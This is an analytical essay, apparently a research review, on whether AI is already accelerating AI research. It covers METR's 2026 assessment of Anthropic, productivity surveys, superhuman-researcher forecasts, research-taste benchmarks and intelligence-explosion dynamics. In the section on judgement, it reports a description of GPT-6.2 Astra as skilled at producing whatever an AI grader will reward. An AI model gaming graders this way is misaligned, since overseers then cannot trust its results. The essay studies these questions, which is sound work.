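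The NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human effort kept producing improvements. One human invention, a training method called Muon, had cut the training time by 21%. Two changes credited to AI systems by the spring of 2026 saved about 1% each. Later models did better in Prime Intellect's version of the contest, but still without a fundamentally new method.

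More capable agents could still start a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of that length lets agents more than double it again for the next generation. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond the ability of current agents, which nobody can know in advance.

### Data as an input

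Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of more compute, so it includes better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data account for most of it. The Qwen3 models, for example, have practically the same design as the older Llama 2 but perform far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger training sets that match the tested skills more closely. Millidge relies on experience in the field and gives little detailed evidence, but proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

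Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind with published model designs and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This supports Millidge's claim, but only at small scale and for a score based mostly on multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han caution that large models may need less careful filtering, and that much research on model design served to make very large training runs possible.

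The loop depends partly on whether AI can keep producing better data. An automated researcher could filter web pages well, since it can train small models on different selections and compare the results. But filtering a fixed stock of pages can improve the data only to a point, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress.

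Models can also make their own data wherever a computer can check their attempts, as it can in much of AI research. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to hold AI systems back in AI research than in other fields. The main doubt is whether synthetic text can replace new human writing in pre-training, which Patel and Han did not test.

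### Which bottlenecks the evidence of 2026 rules out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Tom Davidson (2026) then examined each link in the loop in *Updates from METR report*. He now thinks the first link, from more capable models to more research labour, is much stronger than he used to think, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

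A shortage of experiments would show up in the second link, from labour to total research effort. Compute had kept growing, but no faster than before, so the extra speed had to come from labour. If researchers and experiments were needed in fixed proportions, as in the bottom row of the elasticity table, extra labour would have made almost no difference. Davidson concludes that the evidence rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. The evidence also counts against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate.

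Weaker bottlenecks remain possible. At an elasticity of 0.5, the table easily allows progress to double in speed but caps the speed-up at five times. Davidson always found it most plausible that compute would begin to limit progress somewhat later, and he changed his view of this link only slightly. Algorithms that depend on scale also remain a possible limit, because training compute was still growing while progress sped up.

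On the last link, from research effort to better models, Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. This explanation should be more plausible to anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up, and it would also strengthen the loop. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but says it "could go either way". Outsiders have few ways to check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

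### An experiment that would settle more

If a company ran the randomised test of labour and experimental compute that Cunningham and colleagues propose, it could keep the cost down by using AI labour in place of human labour. With the same 80% and 20% weights as before, these are the results to expect if nobody duplicates anyone else's work:

| What a team receives | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
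|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the AI labour | 7.5 times the effort | 3.6 times | No gain |
| 10 times the compute | 2.1 times | 1.2 times | No gain |
| 10 times both | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Teams that receive both more researchers and more chips are needed to tell whether a shortage of experiments or wasted effort is holding back progress. If even these teams progress only three times as fast, the researchers are probably repeating one another's work or running out of ideas, and more chips alone would not help much.

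The company would have to repeat the test with small and large target models, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether bigger models need bigger experiments. It should also try the winning methods in a much larger training run, to see which gains grow or vanish with scale. The teams would need months, because in a week the AI labour might find only the easiest improvements. The company would then conclude that it didn't need more chips, and progress would stall soon afterwards.

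## Whether AI progress as a whole is already speeding up

No company has published an experiment like that one, so the best evidence on acceleration comes from tracking how fast new models improve. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with far more internal data than outsiders usually get. Most forecasts since then start from METR's findings.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica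 (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

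Each tripling of compute adds about the same number of points to this index. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, doubling the rate at which the index rises means effective compute now grows a hundredfold a year.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

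The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. With released models alone, he writes, one could argue for that view. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, which would mean that part of the rise was a one-off gain.

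According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. It did use free computing credits from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

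Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR worked largely from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

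### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI accounts for 72 percentage points of that increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, therefore estimates that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

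METR reasons partly by elimination and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, a company can also speed up progress by moving the same compute to a more productive use. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent progress across the industry to a rapid rise in the compute used for reinforcement learning. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the total and cannot keep growing so quickly.

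Hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one of whom calls it the biggest factor. Hiring at the old rate would not raise the pace, just as steady growth in compute would not, so hiring could explain a speedup only if Anthropic hired faster or hired better people. METR had the headcount data, but headcount is an imperfect measure, because a few experts may contribute more than many new recruits.

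The most developed rival explanation is a change in training methods. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. That speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

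This explanation fits other evidence on timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace stayed high through 2026. METR credits AI for most of that, but its reasons are redacted. One researcher it interviewed favoured a different cause, also redacted.

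If each company speeds up once, at a different time, the industry can appear to accelerate repeatedly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the total.

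METR's interviews suggest that AI made an important contribution to the speed-up, and the timing fits, since Anthropic's use of agents rose steeply in the same months. But the public evidence for the speed-up is stronger than the evidence for the 80% figure. An outside reader could reasonably believe that AI caused most of the speed-up or less than half of it.

### What companies and their staff report

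Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold as its tools improved. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer.

The fourfold productivity gain that staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams, who compared working with the Mythos Preview model to working without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that for a literal fourfold gain, AI would have to be worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including all their meetings and thinking. It called that very unlikely at the time.

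There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used the company's models. It criticised the small sample and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

OpenAI's figures measure how much its staff use AI. The share of its research compute going to coding inference grew 100-fold, which shows that researchers changed how they work. dprkay reads another OpenAI chart as showing that the top tenth of researchers by AI use each used at least $7,500 of AI output a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Spending on this scale suggests that managers think the agents are useful, but it cannot show how useful they are, because researchers who can start hundreds of agents may use them on work that hardly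 matters.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate these effects by asking about both speed and value. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work the person now does (value). The answers can differ because a researcher may, for example, use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard was never important enough to build by hand. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value.

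Respondents estimated that their value gain was 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It found public results from two of them, and both had clearly exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

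A randomised trial from 2025, now mainly of historical interest, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR started a follow-up but reported in February that its results were unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

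Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rejects claims that the follow-up demonstrated an 18% boost. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Such trials are also getting harder to run because tasks now take so much longer without AI. The old trial is still a useful warning because the developers' estimates of their own time were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

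Counting discoveries avoids relying on people's impressions, though the count also rises when more people or computers are looking. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to test whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. New algorithms are the most relevant of the three because, unlike most new theorems, they can make the next model better.

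### Why the figures differ so much

Gains in code, personal output and overall progress measure different stages of the work, and the gain usually shrinks from one stage to the next. This example starts with Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and makes a simple assumption at each stage:

| Stage | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | As reported | 8 times |
| A researcher's total output | Coding was half the job, and extra code can partly replace other work | 2.8 times |
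| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour and experimental compute matter equally | 1.7 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | Half of past progress came from algorithms and half from growing compute | 1.3 times |

The second and third rows use an elasticity of substitution of 1, which makes each gain the square root of the one above. The last row is the average of 1.7 and 1, because compute grows no faster than before. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with a 30% rise in the pace of progress.

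Researchers at METR disagree about how much extra code increases a researcher's output. One of them, Kwa (2026), argues that an eightfold rise in code implies more than twice the output under all the standard economic models he considered, provided the new code is as good as the old. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and every hour of coding needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could use at most twice as much code as before. Since Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much, either code has replaced other kinds of work, as Kwa's argument requires, or much of the extra code adds little.

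One reader of Kwa's note suggested that extra code can add little because a team may test more ideas for less money but find good ones about as often as before. In another note, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. This finding doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's count, since its engineers merged the code being counted, but it shows that there can be twice as much working code as useful code.

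### The forecasts drawn from METR's report

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows the stages in the table in the other direction, from the overall pace back to the researchers:

1. If overall progress doubled while compute grew at its old rate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
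2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers had to become four to nine times as productive, because each gain has to be squared.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. This raises the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra's tenfold gain means each researcher does ten days of work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

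The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two steps magnify any error in METR's estimate. With equal shares for algorithms and compute, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would imply a labour gain of only 2.6 times, while a speed-up of 3 would imply 25. METR considers both speed-ups possible, so the method could have matched almost any self-report. The result also depends on the weight given to labour in the second step. If that weight were 80%, as in the elasticity table of the previous section, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take a labour gain of about four times instead of nine.

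Cotra then predicts that researchers who are sped up this much will build better models, which will speed them up further. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's data establish at most one change of pace, so they don't show this compounding.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues use several methods, each of which extends a different trend:

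| What the method extends | Step it adds to the data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement of AI models | It keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour gain reported by staff | It keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up from each extra index point | It keeps growing in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
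| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | Automation speeds up further automation | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. In August, the most optimistic of them about AI progress gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

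The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate and data from Anthropic. In August, even the fastest version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR found in November. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's result. If the model was badly wrong, those few futures may match for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. They also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which made the model's forecasts slower.

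*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes forecasts of this kind by comparing METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, with what OpenAI and Google report about real work by their staff. Naam extrapolates METR's measure from the models' index scores and finds that, at an 80% success rate, it is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is not surprising if everyday work is messier than a test, and a constant ratio would not affect the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation. This is a more serious objection, because forecasts of automation depend on how fast AI improves at real work.

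### Automating research and accelerating progress

Many readers of METR's report concluded that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson considers the first conclusion much better supported than the second, because AI turned out to be better at research and improving faster than he had thought.

The second conclusion depends on how strong the loop is after automation. If two laboratories automated all their research on the same day, their results might look similar for the first few months even if only one had a loop strong enough to sustain acceleration.

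METR's central finding is consistent with either future, because it compares one year with an earlier period, while Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends on how much each further index point adds to research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as some evidence against limits that depend on the scale of training, but he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is. He expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and thinks society could not handle that.

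### Evidence to look for in 2027

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement at Anthropic a year later. In dprkay's version of the chart, scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A compounding loop should push the rate well above 29 in 2027, while a one-time gain would leave it near 29 or let it fall. But METR's confidence interval for the past year runs from about 23 to 43 points, so a moderate rise to 35 would be weak evidence. A strong case for compounding would require a rate of 50 or 60 without faster growth in compute or hiring.

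OpenAI's results could help show whether AI or reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI already had its gain from reinforcement learning in 2024 and should not speed up again, even though its researchers now use agents heavily. A second acceleration there in 2027 would be hard to explain by the arrival of reasoning models. If Anthropic kept its new pace but did not exceed it, and OpenAI stayed on its old trend, the reinforcement learning explanation would be much more plausible than it is now.

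The share of compute used for reinforcement learning matters for the same reason. When that share can no longer grow quickly, the extra progress from its growth should fade. If progress kept speeding up anyway, AI labour would be the most likely explanation.

If AI were compounding its own improvement, measures of real work should also grow faster, including the task lengths that OpenAI and Google record internally and the number of algorithmic discoveries that other laboratories can confirm. If benchmark scores sped up but these measures did not, that would suggest that companies had mainly got better at well-specified tests. But the index could also flatten while research sped up, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and a model cannot show much improvement on a test it already passes.

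METR has begun to replace its old tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer than the old ones did. To compare 2027 with 2026, METR will have to run older models on the new tests as well, because otherwise the effect of changing the tests could be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

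## Whether judgement and broad ability improve along with research skill

Models still do badly on the tasks in METR's new tests that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Yet two weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. AI may therefore be able to speed up AI research without getting much better at judgement or most other kinds of work.

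### Fast feedback and slow feedback

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. A model rewriting a kernel might run its new version, time it and try again within a minute, which allows more than a thousand attempts a day. A team that picks a research direction may need three months to learn whether the choice was good, so it gets feedback on about four choices a year. A government that regulates a new technology may wait decades to see the results, and it can't go back and try a different rule.

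People can also disagree about what to learn from a failed research programme. The idea may have been bad, or the team may have been unlucky or short of computing power. No experiment can settle questions of value, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress.

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the forum writer frmsaul (2026) discusses "number-go-up tasks", whose numerical results anyone can check. Developers can easily hand these tasks to AI, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

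Much of the self-improvement loop consists of tasks that aim to improve a measurable result, such as making code faster or training cheaper. For example, Claude sped up training code 52-fold on Anthropic's test, compared with an average of about threefold eleven months earlier. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

### A loop that needs only narrow ability

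Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model. They call an ability narrow if it helps improve algorithms, and broad if it helps produce economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability improves algorithms in turn. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to everyone else grew at its old pace.

Whether broad ability accelerates too depends on the passthrough, which is the percentage by which broad ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition is

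(1 − β) + strength of the narrow loop + change in the passthrough > 1

The last term is the percentage by which the passthrough itself changes when efficiency rises by 1%. Economists call it a superelasticity. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so that algorithms accelerate, but the passthrough shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency. The total is then 0.9, and growth in broad ability slows down. This table sets all three quantities at 100 to begin with:

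| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth rate of efficiency | Passthrough | Growth rate of broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 35 | 71 |
| 10 | 400 | 12.5 | 50 |

Growth in broad ability slows down only if the link between research and everything else keeps getting weaker. If the link were weak but constant, broad ability would grow slowly at first but still accelerate along with the algorithms.

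Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data could weaken the link between research skill and broader ability. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but not at practical work for which good data are scarce. Evidence from past models doesn't show the link weakening, since capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept responding to efficiency about as strongly as before. But the index can include only tasks that somebody knows how to score, so it could miss a weakening link to ability at other tasks.

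### Why the gains might spread

Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp distinction between narrow and broad abilities a strong simplification. Easily checked tasks include much of mathematics and nearly all programming, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Progress might later spread to tasks that are harder to check.

Gains in research skill could spread to other abilities if AI researchers make models more efficient, because a company could then train them on more subjects or let them think longer about each question. Economic growth also produces data. For example, a company that sells AI to hospitals and law firms could record which advice worked and use those records to train later models. AI researchers could also work on judgement directly by looking for better ways to score answers that can't be easily checked.

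Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles. The company also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

That rise is weaker evidence of better judgement than it seems. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes, and many of these tasks have a clear goal and leave only the method open. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but it was easy to tell when the problem was fixed because the crashes stopped.

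### Anthropic's test of research decisions

Anthropic has also compared models with its researchers at deciding what to do next. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and had each propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

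A score of 64% doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments at which they had chosen badly. Even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. On another 127 moments, at which the researchers had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with both win rates would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they chose badly at more than two thirds of all moments.

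The 20% result makes it unlikely that the judge simply preferred Claude's answers. The rise from 51% to 64% is also informative because both models faced the same 129 moments. With so few moments, that 13-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. It suggests that the newer model was better but is a poor guide to how fast this skill is improving.

### TASTE and its November rerun

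Choosing which project to start comes earlier and is harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 project proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and models have to pick the one that researcher preferred.

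Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at agentic work. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. A more common method, which works for only 50 of the pairs, gives an estimate of 83%.

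Newer models have not improved on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Each score has an error of about ten points either way, so a result slightly below 50% may be bad luck, but one far below it would mean that the model consistently favours proposals that researchers dislike.

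Part of the failure has a specific cause that developers could probably fix. The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although they had the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. Longer thinking also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

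The human standard is not very reliable either. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The 77% applies only to the clear cases left after the selection. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

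Nobody carried out the projects, so the test can show whether models prefer the same projects as ten researchers, but not whether the models or the researchers can pick projects that succeed.

### Why tests of research taste disagree

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and they can learn from their experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that differences in programming skill would not affect the scores. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

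Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on TasteVal. He adds that TasteVal may measure experimental design more than taste, and that leaked information may have raised Astra's score. Still, Astra leads this test of research taste and scores below chance on another, TASTE. The tests' formats help explain the difference. A model taking TasteVal gets a result after every experiment and can change course, whereas in TASTE it has one chance to predict an opinion.

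*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

The larger *IdeaTaste* study (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The results were more mixed. The models came close to the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test has the opposite weakness from TasteVal, because it would count a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody published it in 2026.

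### Scores that can go to infinity

The choice of measure can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency in using experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the same models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Steady improvement can look like a sudden acceleration when the last few points take much more computing time to gain. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 hours of computing, 65 after 20 hours and 67.5 after 40 hours. A series of models that scores 60, 62.5, 65 and 67.5 improves by the same amount each time. But the expert would need 10, about 14, 20 and 40 hours to match them, so measured in hours, the final step is much larger than the others.

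Ord's example of time between failures is an extreme case of this. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right makes one mistake every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it makes one every 100, and at 99.9% one every 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although accuracy has risen by only 10 percentage points from where it started.

Either measure can be the right one. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of such jobs. Raising that to 99.9% lets it finish 90%. But a system that never failed at familiar jobs might still be unable to judge which new job was worth doing.

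Ord adds that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion, because the standard equations only represent adding more researchers of the same ability. If judgement didn't improve either, a laboratory could end up with a million researchers who all favoured the same bad projects.

Scores such as TASTE's cannot exceed 100%, and the practical ceiling is lower where experts disagree. Comparing a flat TASTE score with a 50-fold research speed-up therefore exaggerates the difference between them. A fair comparison would express both as percentages, or convert both into the amount of human work the model could replace.

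### What the loop needs from judgement

Recursive self-improvement requires research judgement, but it may not require wisdom about what is worth building, because a better training method works equally well whether or not building the next model was a good idea.

TasteVal suggests that a lack of research judgement already limits models only slightly when they choose experiments. It may limit them more when they choose projects, where models did worse than people in TASTE and the political science test. For now, companies can get around this by letting people choose. METR found that progress roughly doubled at a company that worked this way. This shows that models with poor judgement can speed up research under human direction, but not that they could do so alone.

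Poor judgement could still slow a laboratory down. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward. He calls this mixture a "nightmare combination". An automated laboratory run by such a model might produce many results that scored well but were not useful. Mowshowitz nevertheless doubts that research taste will limit recursive self-improvement.

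His worry fits the evidence better than the hope that unwise systems will be slow to improve. Unless a lack of wisdom about which goals to pursue causes a failure serious enough to halt the research, it mostly affects what people and AI systems do with the results rather than how quickly they get them.

### A test of whether judgement sets the pace

A company could learn more about AI agents' judgement by running two research programmes side by side for a year, starting with the same agents and using equal computing power. Experienced researchers would choose the projects in one programme, and the agents would choose them in the other. Each programme would use its own discoveries to improve its agents every few months, so that the effects of good or bad choices could compound. The company would then compare how much each programme had improved algorithmic efficiency, measuring this in training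 runs much larger than those the agents had used to test their ideas.

It would also give each generation of agents decisions that are unrelated to AI research and whose results become known later, such as judging which of several public policies will meet its goals. The company would have to keep these decisions out of the agents' training.

If the programme run by agents fell further behind in each round, poor research judgement would be slowing the loop. If it kept up but the agents got no better at the outside decisions, the loop could run on narrow ability alone, and a lack of wisdom would not slow it. If it kept up and the agents also got better at the outside decisions, gains in research skill would be carrying over to broader judgement. A test of a few weeks would be too short, because the agents could do well for months on good ideas that people had already suggested.

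## Whether rules, company policies or voluntary restraint can slow the loop

People can slow AI development even if AI systems never learn when to stop, but only where the work depends on somebody's permission or cooperation. Restraint can delay the next round of improvement or stop one kind of work until somebody reverses the decision. It can also redirect work to another place, company or purpose, which may leave the overall pace unchanged.

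### Local opposition to data centres

Town councils and county boards have probably disrupted AI developers' plans more in 2026 than any AI law has. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of American data centre projects that developers cancelled this year after sustained local opposition. They cancelled about half of that between July and September, more than in all of 2025.

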